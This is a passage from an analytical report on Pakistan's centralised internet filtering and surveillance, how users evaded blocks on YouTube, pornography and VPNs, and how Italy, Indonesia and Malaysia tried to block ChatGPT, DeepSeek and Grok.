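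Maat copies its rules between machines through a shared database, so an operator can change a rule once and have many machines apply it. Under the 2012 plan, each box would have loaded a new list once a day.

The rules sometimes fail, and the manual shows engineers searching the live rule tables by number to find out why. The code is also fragile. Ablove and colleagues, quoted by Cimpanu, describe core components written in a programming language that does not guard against memory errors, with pieces copied from several third parties. In one case, an upgrade to a database called AppSketch caused Sapp to restart. At an international gateway, such a restart could affect everyone whose traffic passes through it.

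According to Lantern, the Pakistani sites labelled TWA, PCAP and MSH had inspection equipment from the Chinese company Huawei alongside Geedge's filter. These abbreviations fit Transworld Associates, Pak Capital and Misri Shah, three of the four sites on Amnesty's list. The Huawei equipment blocked Internet calls that used a common calling protocol unless they involved an approved address.

### What the gateway can read of encrypted traffic

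When a connection is encrypted, the gateway can usually read the site's name but not the page. Lantern describes a session log that also has a field for a fingerprint of the message that opens the connection. Programs compose this message in slightly different ways, so the fingerprint can help identify the browser or VPN app that sent it.

Another field records whether the device used Encrypted Client Hello, a newer technique that hides even the site's name. If it did, the operator can only block the IP address, block all connections that use the technique, or let them through.

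The proxy can read encrypted content by posing as the website to the user and as the user to the website, and decrypting the traffic in between. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* lists such interception among the product's functions. But the proxy has to present its own certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. A browser will show a warning unless the user's device trusts the certificate's issuer, and some apps will refuse to connect because they accept only certificates chosen by their developer. The gateway's log has fields for these refusals, so Geedge evidently expected them.

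There is no sign that the PTA used the proxy this way on a large scale. According to Amnesty International, an operator of the Pakistani installation could read e-mail that a badly configured mail server sends unencrypted, and could insert spyware into unencrypted web requests. Amnesty's list of capabilities does not include reading pages sent over HTTPS. WMS 2.0 therefore has much the same limitation as older filters when dealing with encrypted sites.

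### Changing the rules without the ISPs

With WMS 2.0, the PTA can change the rules itself instead of sending lists to dozens of companies. Telecom companies are still involved, and Amnesty International's *کنٹرول کے سائے* (2025), the Urdu summary of its findings, describes the PTA as using the system through local providers. But individual ISPs can no longer delay new blocks.

This makes short blocks practical. In August 2022, under WMS 1.0, YouTube became unreachable for a few hours during a live speech by former prime minister Imran Khan. Timing a block to a speech would be awkward if the PTA had to write to every ISP. However, YouTube remained available on some networks. Their traffic may not have passed through the central equipment, or the PTA may have relied on ISPs for that block and some did not comply. Either way, about four years after the first tender, the state still could not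 block a major site for everyone.

There is less evidence of what WMS 2.0 blocked than of where it was installed. Just before the general election of 8 February 2024, OONI's volunteers found several sites blocked, including those of Khan's party, the PTI, and the investigative news outlet Fact Focus. Dawn reports that Amnesty took this as evidence that telecom companies were using the new firewall effectively. The timing is consistent with this, since the equipment had been in place at four sites two months earlier. But OONI's measurements have the same weakness as Nabi's, and blocking by the ISPs could have produced the same result.

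Uneven blocking is also harder to interpret under the new system. InterSecLab found that Geedge's customers can tailor the rules to each region. If a site fails in Quetta and loads in Lahore, the cause could be a lax ISP in Lahore or a deliberate choice by the PTA. Before 2018, a lax ISP would have been the natural explanation.

According to Dawn, the system can block two million active sessions at a time. That is a small fraction of the country's broadband subscriptions, and a single phone can have many sessions open at once. This capacity is probably plenty for enforcing a list of banned sites, because a blocked session is usually short, but it might not be enough to block, session by session, a service that most of the country was trying to use.

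### A record of who visited what

A filter has to identify a traffic flow before blocking or allowing it. Saving that information takes little extra effort, so a central filter can easily become a central record of what people do online.

The log that Lantern describes records the site's name in the same entry as the user's phone number, subscriber number and handset number. Since operators verify the identity of SIM buyers, a phone number can usually be traced to a named person. Amnesty International says that the operator of WMS 2.0 can see who visited a website and from which phone and SIM, with the help of NADRA, which holds the country's identity records. The log would include visits to sites that are not banned as well as failed attempts to open banned ones.

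It is less certain how much of this the PTA stores. In a passage quoted by Dawn, Amnesty says only that Geedge's products "might be storing" records of calls, browsing sessions and unencrypted e-mail. OSnews quotes a longer list of capabilities from InterSecLab, which includes tracking phones' locations in real time and giving individual users reputation scores. That list covers everything Geedge's systems can do, and a customer need not use all of it.

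The Pakistani state can spy on people without a central filter, through a separate system called the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), which works provider by provider. The PTA requires each telecom company to install LIMS and to be capable of putting up to 2 per cent of its customers under surveillance at once, or more than four million people in total. Officers of the military's Inter-Services Intelligence can use it to retrieve a person's calls, text messages and location from a phone number. According to Dawn, the technology has been in use in Pakistan since 2007, years before the state began to centralise its filtering. WMS 2.0 adds a second set of records, which the regulator collects at the gateways without having to ask the user's ISP.

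### What happened when Sandvine left

Sandvine withdrew from Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). In February 2024 the United States placed the company on a sanctions list for enabling authoritarian governments to monitor and censor the web. It removed Sandvine from the list that October, after the company had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies. Sandvine now trades as AppLogic Networks.

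The sanctions cannot have caused the change of supplier in Pakistan, because Geedge's system was already running at four sites in December 2023. Pakistan may even have chosen Geedge before Sandvine decided to leave. Lantern reports that a company timeline in the leak lists a project Geedge won in May 2021 in an unnamed "South Asian country". If that country was Pakistan, which seems likely, the state had been arranging a replacement for about two years.

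Sandvine, a Canadian company, could withdraw its staff and support, but the equipment it had already sold stayed in Pakistan. Early versions of WMS 2.0 ran partly on Sandvine hardware, and the fibre taps from Niagara Networks also came from WMS 1.0. A Hamson, one of the importers of Sandvine's equipment, helped to install and maintain the new system.

Another foreign supplier, the French company Thales, had more leverage in principle. It provided the licensing component for Geedge's servers, which Amnesty International says will not operate without it, so a supplier might be able to disable the firewall by letting a licence lapse. A leaked note in Lantern (2026) casts doubt on this. The operating system licence at the Pakistani site expired on 21 October 2023, but the machines kept obtaining authorisation from a local licence server and continued to work.

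An outbound restriction on filtering equipment therefore has most effect before delivery. Afterwards, it can deny the buyer repairs, updates and new features. Updates matter because, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out, they can give Geedge's foreign customers functions first tested in China. But Pakistan could turn to another seller for repairs, updates and features. Sandvine's exit may have made the change of supplier more expensive or more hurried, although no published figures show this. It also left Pakistan with a system that Amnesty considers more advanced than the old one.

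### Amnesty's criticism and the replies

Amnesty International argues that Pakistani law fails to protect people from mass surveillance because it lacks essential safeguards and the authorities often ignore the ones it has. The Fair Trial Act requires a warrant for access to intercepted data, but court records show that no agency ever obtained one for information held in LIMS. Amnesty also objects that the PTA rarely tells users before it blocks something, so they find out when a page fails to load.

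A journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had contacted, even on WhatsApp. He now goes months without speaking to his family because he fears making them targets. His account concerns phone calls and messages, so it is more relevant to LIMS than to the web filter.

Amnesty also objects to the secrecy of the purchase. The PTA held a tender for WMS 1.0, but there was no public tender for WMS 2.0, and its cost is unknown. According to media reports that Amnesty cites, the government redirected 5 billion rupees (about $18 million) in November 2023 from the ICT R&D Fund, the body that had advertised for a national filter in 2012. Another report says 5 billion rupees came from the Universal Service Fund. In early 2024 the government approved a further 10 billion rupees for a broader programme that also covers cybersecurity,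 so outsiders cannot tell how much of it went to the firewall.

Amnesty wrote to 20 companies and nine government bodies about its findings, but only Niagara Networks and AppLogic answered its questions. Inkstick's *The US Tech Behind Pakistani Digital Surveillance* quotes Niagara as saying that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers". AppLogic told The Globe and Mail that it had not been aware of Geedge, and that any hardware Geedge reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. If that is true, as it may well be, export controls aimed at specialised censorship products could miss much of what such a system needs. The German and Canadian export authorities only acknowledged Amnesty's letters, and Geedge and Thales did not reply.

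The Pakistani government did not reply either, and the PTA and three ministries did not answer questions from Reuters. The only official account emerged in court and was about LIMS. Khan's wife, Bushra Bibi, brought a case in the Islamabad High Court after recordings of her private calls leaked. The defence ministry and the intelligence agencies denied that they could tap phones. Under questioning, the PTA then admitted that it had ordered phone companies to install LIMS for "designated agencies".

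## Traffic records and surveys of how users responded

How well a block works depends on how users respond to it as well as on where the filter is. The best evidence from Pakistan on user responses concerns two blocks that predate the national firewall, one on pornography from late 2011 and one on YouTube from September 2012. One ISP recorded its customers' traffic before and after both blocks, and two groups of users answered surveys about how they got around the blocking.

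### Six recordings from one ISP

*A Look at the Consequences of Internet Censorship Through an ISP Lens* (Khattak, Javed and colleagues, 2014) analysed the recordings, and Khattak's doctoral thesis, *Characterization of Internet censorship from multiple perspectives* (2017), gave a fuller account. The ISP, which asked to remain anonymous, served homes and small offices and reached the rest of the world through Transworld's cable in Karachi. It recorded the traffic between its customers and its main router six times, for 6 to 21 hours each time. The last two recordings don't include home customers, so the findings on YouTube come only from small offices.

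| Small offices | Blocks in force | Unencrypted to encrypted traffic | Lookups through the ISP's own DNS | Video as share of unencrypted web traffic | YouTube's share of that video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2011 | None | 40.7 : 1 | 99.9% | 45.5% | 97.9% |
| 22 October 2011 | None | 38.2 : 1 | 99.6% | 53.6% | 97.6% |
| 21 December 2011 | Pornography | 23.7 : 1 | 98.2% | 50.2% | 98.5% |
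| 28 February 2012 | Pornography | 17.8 : 1 | 91.9% | 54.3% | 96.9% |
| 18 September 2012 | Pornography, YouTube | 3.2 : 1 | 68.8% | 11.7% | 15.8% |
| 2 August 2013 | Pornography, YouTube | 3.3 : 1 | 74.1% | 5.5% | 0% |

The lookup figures count only DNS lookups for YouTube and pornographic sites.

The ratio of unencrypted to encrypted traffic fell from about 38:1 in October 2011 to 3.2:1 on 18 September 2012, the day of the YouTube block. But it had already dropped to about 18:1 by February, and there is no recording from the nearly seven months between then and the block. On the day of the block, the ratio hardly changed from hour to hour. Khattak took this to mean that customers had switched to encrypted connections before the recording began that morning. Some of the change could have come earlier and for other reasons, since large websites were moving to HTTPS in those years.

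The recordings also cover different times of day. The four made before the YouTube block all began in the evening and ran through the night, while the two later ones cover only daytime hours. People probably watch more video in the evening and send more encrypted e-mail at work, so part of the shift may be unrelated to the block.

Most YouTube viewing seems to have stopped when the site was blocked, rather than moving elsewhere, at least in offices during the working day. Khattak concluded that most users had switched to encrypted tunnels to watch video, but the traffic volumes do not support this. In February 2012, the offices downloaded about 1.14 gigabytes of YouTube video and 0.12 gigabytes of encrypted data for every gigabyte of other unencrypted web traffic. On the day of the block, those figures were 0.02 and 0.35. Even if all the extra encrypted data was YouTube video, it replaced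 only about a fifth of the lost YouTube traffic. Video from rival sites rose from 0.04 to 0.11 gigabytes, which replaced roughly another 7 per cent. These estimates are rough because the customers and hours differ and Khattak's count of encrypted traffic excludes some VPN protocols.

Rival sites took over the remaining unencrypted video. DailyMotion, a French site, had 82 per cent of it on the day of the block. Eleven months later it had 41 per cent and Tune.pk, a Pakistani site, had 58 per cent. Tune.pk, which let viewers report offensive videos, downloaded YouTube's videos and served them from its own computers, so some of its audience was still watching YouTube's material.

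### Two layers of blocking in 2012

The ISP blocked sites partly by having its own DNS server send false replies. Other DNS servers gave the correct address, so customers could get past this layer by switching to one of them, and many did. This did not work for YouTube, because a second filter blocked the web request itself.

In September 2012 this second filter redirected requests to a machine belonging to one of the two carriers with international lines, PTCL or Transworld. Khattak inferred that ISPs tampered with DNS while the carriers blocked web requests. If so, a carrier was already blocking YouTube for a smaller ISP seven months before the networks Nabi studied began showing the same warning page. Central filtering probably arrived more gradually than Nabi's before-and-after comparison suggests.

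The carrier's filter did not stop all YouTube traffic at first. On the day of the block, about 16 per cent of the unencrypted video still came from YouTube, roughly half of it from storage servers inside the ISP and half from abroad. Khattak suspected that the carrier's equipment could not cope with the full load, but a filter at the carrier could not have stopped the half that never left the ISP.

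### The pornography block and its substitutes

Traffic to pornographic sites is a useful comparison because the block was easy to evade. In December 2011 and February 2012, the ISP enforced it only through its own DNS server, so customers could open any site on the list by switching to another DNS server. Few customers did so. Blocked sites supplied 9 per cent of the pornography that home customers downloaded in December and 4 per cent in February. In the offices, the share was below 1 per cent in both months.

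Most people went to sites not on the list. In the December recording, Khattak found 226 blocked pornographic domains and 1,181 that still worked. About 70 per cent of users who tried to open a blocked site opened another pornographic site within five minutes. New sites rose to the top of the rankings, and the authorities made little effort to add them to the list.

The block may still have reduced viewing. In homes, pornography fell from 7–9 per cent of unencrypted web traffic to about 4 per cent, and in offices it fell from almost 12 per cent to 2–4 per cent. Part of the drop could be viewing that moved to encrypted connections. The encrypted share of office traffic was rising at the same time, though it remained small until the YouTube block.

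### Two surveys of technically trained users

In 2013 Nabi asked personal contacts how they reached blocked sites, and 67 replied, mostly fellow computer scientists. About 45 per cent used public VPNs and 24 per cent used web proxies, websites that fetch other pages for a visitor. Another 11 per cent used proxy software.

Khattak ran a larger survey about a year after the last recording and received 770 responses, three-quarters of them from men. The survey went out through mailing lists and classroom discussions in computer science and engineering departments at two universities, in Islamabad and Lahore. Both surveys are therefore better evidence of what a skilled user could do than of what the typical user did.

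Khattak asked people what they would do if a friend sent them a link to a popular YouTube video. Respondents could choose several answers, and 53 per cent said they would use a proxy or another method to watch it, while 23 per cent would look for it on another site. Elsewhere the thesis gives these figures as 39 and 17 per cent, apparently because it divides by the number of answers instead of the number of people. It also reports that 57 per cent of participants used encrypted VPN software to reach YouTube, but that figure seems to be a share of answers too, taken from a question about which tools they would recommend to a friend.

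Even this group found evasion tiresome. Only 21 per cent said all their methods were easy to use, and 36 per cent would ignore the friend's link because getting around the block was too much trouble for one video. The share who watched YouTube on a phone fell from 46 per cent before the block to 16 per cent afterwards, while 84 per cent still watched on a home computer. Phones now account for nearly all of Pakistan's broadband subscriptions, though VPN apps have become easier to use since then.

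### Copies of blocked pages

Nabi also tested whether users could read copies of the sites without contacting the sites themselves. Nabi requested every site on the list through a free delivery network that stored copies of web pages on volunteers' and universities' machines, and also looked for the copies kept by search engines. All 307 sites were available both ways.

More than a third of the 307 sites opened normally anyway, which makes the number less impressive. But it includes all 184 sites still blocked after April 2013, so the new system had not closed this gap. A stored page can be a good replacement for a blog or a news article but is a poor one for YouTube, because a copy of the home page does not contain the videos.

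### Four patterns of evasion

The recordings, surveys and tests point to four ways of getting around a block:

1. Changing the lookup service: the user asks a DNS server that the ISP does not run for the site's address.
2. Using an encrypted tunnel: the user's traffic travels encrypted to a computer beyond the filter, which then contacts the site.
3. Going through an intermediary: another service holds a copy of the page or relays the request, as unauthorised resellers do with requests to AI models.
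4. Switching to a substitute: the user gives up on the blocked site and uses a similar one.

The categories overlap. A web proxy that encrypts its connections is both a tunnel and an intermediary, and Tune.pk was a substitute site that also held copies.

Switching to another DNS service is the workaround that central filtering weakens most. An ISP that blocks only on its own DNS server misses lookups sent to other servers, but a carrier or gateway that uses DNS injection, which sends false replies, can also catch unencrypted lookups on their way abroad. Encrypting the lookup avoids this, but the filter can usually still detect the site's name in the connection that follows and block it.

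Central filtering also defeats one kind of intermediary that Nisar and colleagues tested, a relay through a customer of a Pakistani ISP that blocks less. The relay can't get around the block when both ISPs' traffic passes through the same filter. Against an intermediary abroad, the advantage of central filtering is speed, because one new rule can block the intermediary for the whole country. The regulator still has to find it first, and blocking a search engine or a large content delivery network will also stop much lawful use.

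An encrypted tunnel is much harder to filter. A filter at the gateway cannot read the tunnel's contents either, so the operator has to recognise the tunnel itself, for instance from the fingerprint that the Geedge gateway can log, and then decide whether to block it. Central filtering hardly affects the use of substitute sites. A central list can be updated faster than fifty separate ones, but that helps little if the authorities add few of the new sites, as in 2012.

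Whether switching to another video site counts as evasion depends on what the state wanted to stop. If the target was YouTube as a company, the block succeeded each time a viewer moved to DailyMotion, but a copy on Tune.pk would defeat a block meant to stop people from watching a particular film.

### Damage to other services

Several blocks affected people who had no interest in the banned material. According to Nabi, Pakistan blocked all of Blogspot for two months in 2006 in an attempt to block twelve websites for blasphemous content.

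In 2008, the Pakistani authorities objected to some YouTube videos, and PTCL announced a false route to YouTube's addresses so that requests from within Pakistan would go nowhere. The announcement spread abroad, and networks in other countries began sending their YouTube traffic to Pakistan, which cut much of the world off from the site. A small ISP with no direct foreign connection could not have caused this as easily. Blocking closer to the border increases the number of people a mistake can reach.

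The 2012 ban disrupted Google's app store along with Maps and the other services that shared YouTube's addresses. In Khattak's survey, about 30 per cent of respondents had recently been unable to reach some other Google service at least once, though ordinary faults may explain some of this. The ISP in the study also lost money. Google had given Pakistani ISPs free servers that stored YouTube videos locally, and before the ban this ISP's storage servers supplied about three-quarters of its customers' video. Afterwards the ISP retired them and bought more international bandwidth, because the rival sites' videos came from abroad.

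In the summer of 2024, Internet connections across Pakistan slowed down. The government blamed damaged submarine cables and the use of VPNs. Freedom House (2025) instead blames the new filtering technology from China. Geedge's equipment had been at four sites since December 2023, so its installation alone does not explain a slowdown the following summer, but new functions or faulty rules might. The two explanations are partly compatible, because VPN traffic bypasses copies of web content stored inside Pakistan and adds to the load on the cables, and many people were using VPNs because the state had blocked X, formerly Twitter. In August 2024 the Pakistan Software Houses Association, a trade body, warned that the disruption could cost the economy up to $300 million. That figure is an upper limit, and it comes from a group that represents the companies that were losing business.

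### VPN registration, blocking and licensing

The state has tried to control VPNs since 2010, when it began registering them. In August 2011 the government ordered ISPs to stop customers using any technology that let them browse privately, including VPNs, according to Techdirt's *Pakistan Officially Bans All Encryption Online* (2011). The order had no obvious effect at the ISP Khattak studied, where the encrypted share of office traffic grew between October 2011 and September 2012.

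Enforcement became more serious in 2024. In September an official said the state would not block VPNs, but on 10 November users began to report that theirs had stopped working, according to the Internet Society's *Pakistan's Open, Globally-Connected Internet is Under Threat*. About 20,500 VPNs were registered at the time. The News' *PTA initiates process to block unregistered VPNs* cites insiders who said the government was temporarily blocking some VPNs to get them to register. On 16 November the interior ministry and the Federal Investigation Agency told the PTA to block all unregistered VPNs, citing terrorism, pornography and blasphemy, as Global Voices' *The great Pakistan firewall and use of religion as a tool* (2024) reports. The PTA said people in Pakistan were making nearly 20 million attempts a day to open pornographic sites. One visit can generate several attempts, but evidently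 thirteen years of blocking had not ended the demand.

Most people could not have registered a VPN. The scheme was open to companies, freelancers, embassies, banks and call centres, according to The News' *Pakistan’s VPN policy threatens access for ordinary internet users*. Companies and freelancers had to supply documents and a fixed IP address from their ISP, which the PTA could exempt from any block. Shahzad Arshad, who chaired the ISPs' association, said in The News' *What PTA’s VPN registration policy means for users* that blocking every unregistered VPN was "virtually impossible" because the technology keeps adapting. The government later acknowledged that it had no legal basis for a blanket ban, according to Freedom House findings reported in Profit's *Pakistan ranked ‘Not Free’ in global internet freedom index*.

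The PTA then turned from VPN users to the companies that sell VPNs. Its earlier warnings had "failed to yield the desired results", according to Dawn's *PTA commences licencing of VPN service providers under CVAS regime* (2025), and in November 2025 it announced the first five licensed providers. The News reports that their customers do not have to register an IP address or phone number with the PTA. But licensed providers must give security agencies access through their hardware, as Jain (2026) reports in *Pakistan Blocks Major VPN Services Under New Licensing Rules*, so the state has gone back to imposing duties on companies one at a time. A VPN company can see which sites its customers visit even when it cannot read the pages, so the agencies' access could give the state much of what a VPN hides from the gateway.

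Licensing also gives the PTA a reason to block VPNs that compete with the licensed ones. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many users reported that popular foreign VPNs had stopped working. Tom's Guide's *4.6 billion people were affected by internet censorship in 2025* describes these as surprise blocks, after a year in which Pakistan tried several times to ban VPN use but stopped short of a full ban. User reports cannot show how many networks were involved or how many VPNs still worked.

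Pakistan had nine licensed VPN providers and more than 30,000 registered users by late January, according to MEA Tech Watch's *PTA licenses 9 local VPN providers, over 30,000 users registered* (2026). The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *List of Licensed VPN Service Providers* includes a tenth company, added on 18 February 2026. Thirty thousand users is about one for every 5,600 broadband subscriptions, so unless VPN use has become very rare, most of it still happens outside the register.

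## What happened when states blocked AI services on their networks

Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and China have tried to keep residents from using particular AI services. Their methods ranged between an order to the provider and a national filter like Pakistan's. There are no published figures for the coverage of these blocks, but one natural experiment and several reports from users give some idea of what got through.

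### What a filter can read of a request to a model

A filter at the ISP or the gateway can read the address of a model provider's server and usually its name, but the rest of the request is encrypted, including any clue to its purpose. A student with chemistry homework and someone who wants help with a weapon contact the same server, so the filter has to treat them alike.

Encryption does not hide the size and timing of packets, which reveal a little more about the traffic. A model usually sends its answer in small pieces as it composes it, while a web page arrives in one burst. An operator could train a program to recognise this pattern, perhaps even inside a VPN tunnel, but most traffic has nothing to do with AI, so even a low error rate would block many unrelated connections. Suppose one connection in a thousand goes to an AI model, and the program catches 95 per cent of those but also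 flags 1 per cent of everything else (all invented figures). Out of a million connections, it would stop 950 to AI models and 9,990 others.

### Models on shared cloud addresses

A model with its own server name is easy to block, because one rule for that name stops every direct request. Blocking by IP address is less reliable. ChatGPT's website, for example, sits behind Cloudflare, a delivery network that puts many unrelated sites on the same addresses.

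Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to AI models through their clouds. If the Lahore firm uses a model this way, its packets go to addresses that may serve many other customers and that the cloud company can change. Blocking those addresses could disrupt other services, as the YouTube ban disrupted Google Maps and Drive in 2012.

Filtering by server name can be only as precise as the cloud company's naming allows. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has its own server names, so a filter could block it without affecting a shop that hosts its website on Amazon's cloud. But Bedrock offers models from many developers under the same names, so the filter could not block one developer's models and leave the rest available.

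A model inside another company's product is even harder to block. If a firm in Dubai builds a translation app on the model and the Lahore firm uses the app, a Pakistani filter can read only the app's name, because the request to the model passes between two computers abroad. To block the model, the state would have to find and block every app built on it.

### When the server name is encrypted

With Encrypted Client Hello, the browser encrypts the real server name using a key that the site publishes in DNS. Only an outer name stays readable, usually that of the content delivery network. If many sites share the outer name and the IP addresses, the operator can no longer tell an AI service from a newspaper on the same delivery network. The operator can still identify a model that has its own IP addresses.

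An ISP can interfere earlier, during the DNS lookup that delivers the key. If it controls the lookup, it can withhold the key, and the browser will then send the site's name in readable form. Users can prevent this by encrypting their lookups too. Major browsers support Encrypted Client Hello, but a program that calls an API will use it only if the developer's tools support it.

In 2020 China blocked every connection that used an earlier version of the technique, when few sites depended on it. Blocking the current version in the same way would break more ordinary sites as more of them adopt it.

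### Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, objecting that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. The Garante addressed the order to OpenAI and placed no requirements on ISPs.

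OpenAI had 20 days to explain itself but blocked users in Italy immediately, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In its *ChatGPT* press release, the Garante then offered to suspend its restriction if OpenAI took certain steps by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training, according to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

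OpenAI obeyed the Garante's order within days, but the dispute over the later fine took years. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

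### What the ban did to software developers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the sudden ban as a natural experiment. They took their data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every public action. They then compared developers in Italy with developers in nearby countries:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

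Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the countries in the same week. The method assumes that Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in neighbouring countries.

The 2023 version of the study covered 8,193 developers in Italy, Austria and France. It mainly measured whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download, on a given day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by 1 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in Austria and France between the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the same days after it. This 1.2-point difference was half the average chance of 2.4 per cent, so the study reported a fall in output of around 50 per cent. The effect disappeared after two working days.

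That figure is uncertain because releases are rare and the standard error was 0.5 points. The true fall could plausibly have been anything from a tenth to nine-tenths. There was no significant change in the other three measures of activity, or among developers who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first version and dropped the 50 per cent result. They now had more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison countries and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall, output did not change significantly, but the effects differed by experience, which they judged by the age of the GitHub account:

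| Developers | Chance of productive activity on a given day | Chance of closing an issue | Acceptance of proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No clear change | Down 0.45 points (average 1.4%) | No clear change |
| Less experienced (account from 2017 or later) | Up 1.9 points (average 23.4%) | No clear change | Up by nearly half |
| Experienced (account from before 2017) | No clear change | Down 0.8 points (average 2.0%) | No clear change |

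Losing ChatGPT seems to have slowed experienced developers' routine work on issues, which are reported bugs or requests for changes. Newer developers produced slightly more code, and project owners accepted more of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer developers had been wasting time on answers they couldn't recognise as faulty, though they allow that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

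To test whether something other than the ban could explain the pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022. The effects vanished in both cases. The increase in accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The increase in activity is less certain, since it was only marginally significant on two of the three measures. Account age is a rough guide to experience, since an experienced user can open a new account.

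GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. The study therefore measures only the loss of one chatbot for four days in 2023, and its results are weak evidence of what would happen if a state banned the far more capable coding tools of 2026.

### How Italians got around it

Both versions of the study also looked at evasion, comparing Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted estimate from other EU countries of what would have happened without the ban. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale, which runs from 0 to 100. The average for the week was about 21 points. The scale measures search interest relative to the rest of the period, not the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

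Searches for VPNs do not show how many people used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use. They did have figures for Tor, the anonymity network. The number of people who connected to Tor in the ordinary way hardly changed, but the number who used bridges, unlisted entry points that are hard for a firewall to recognise, rose by about 9 per cent.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges so that ChatGPT would be less likely to turn them away. This is doubtful, because a bridge disguises only the user's connection to Tor, and OpenAI would still see the address where the traffic left Tor. A bridge does help on an office network that blocks Tor, and they note that many employers prohibit such tools, so some of the increase may have come from people at work.

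*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers that uses the Italian ban, also found that VPN searches rose during it and then fell back. It points out that evasion makes a ban look less consequential than it is. If the people who evade the ban lose nothing and otherwise resemble everyone else, then:

measured effect = (1 − share who evaded the ban) × effect of actually losing access

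If, for example, a quarter of developers evaded the ban and measured output fell by 6 per cent, the loss among those who were cut off was 8 per cent. The study used only the first week of the ban to limit this problem. But VPN searches jumped on the first working day, so some developers were probably back on ChatGPT for most of that week.

Neither study shows how much of Italians' ChatGPT use stopped. OpenAI was in the best position to find out, for instance by counting the Italian accounts that suddenly began connecting from abroad.

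### Italy's 2025 order on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that European data protection law did not apply to them and that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the legal argument and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante used the same article of the GDPR as in 2023. It checked the service that day and found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in.

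The order had little effect on this. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that people who already had the app could go on using it. The Garante then wrote to AIIP, an association of ISPs that does not include the largest ones, such as TIM and Fastweb. The Garante pointed out the offence but could not demand a block, because no Italian law let it do so on privacy grounds. The ISPs said they were open to dialogue but did not block anything. The Garante told the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that without a power to block services, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

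Removal from the app stores was the only barrier for new users, and in one respect it was stronger than a network block. TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* explains that a VPN does not change the country of a person's app store account. Italians who wanted the app therefore had to get it some other way, but they could still use the website.

Fifteen months later DeepSeek still had Italian users. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed a separate investigation that April after DeepSeek agreed to put Italian-language warnings about false answers below its chat window. DeepSeek was evidently willing to meet an Italian authority's demands when they didn't require it to leave Italy.

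### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and were posting them on X. Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs suspended access to Grok on 10 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*, the ministry relied on Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, whose Article 9 requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems.

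Malaysia restricted Grok a day later. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 among other laws. SoyaCincau's *MCMC Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026) reports that X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which the regulator considered insufficient. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the Philippines also blocked Grok for a time.

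Despite the blocks, people in both countries were still reaching Grok on 19 January by changing their DNS settings or using a VPN, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). If changing DNS servers was enough, at least some ISPs were blocking Grok only on their own DNS servers. DNS injection further along the network path would have prevented that workaround, as it did in Pakistan.

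Many people did not need a workaround, because Grok is also part of X, which stayed open. Nusantara Notes' *Grok blocked* (2026) reports that its Indonesia-based author could still use Grok there. Indonesia had blocked the separate Grok service, but the version inside X, where the images were spreading, remained available to at least some users.

OONI's volunteers have run more than 22 million tests on 534 Indonesian networks since 2014. If some of them tested Grok that month, the data would be enough to compare ISPs. But neither OONI nor NetBlocks, which also monitors outages, seems to have published an analysis of the Grok blocks.

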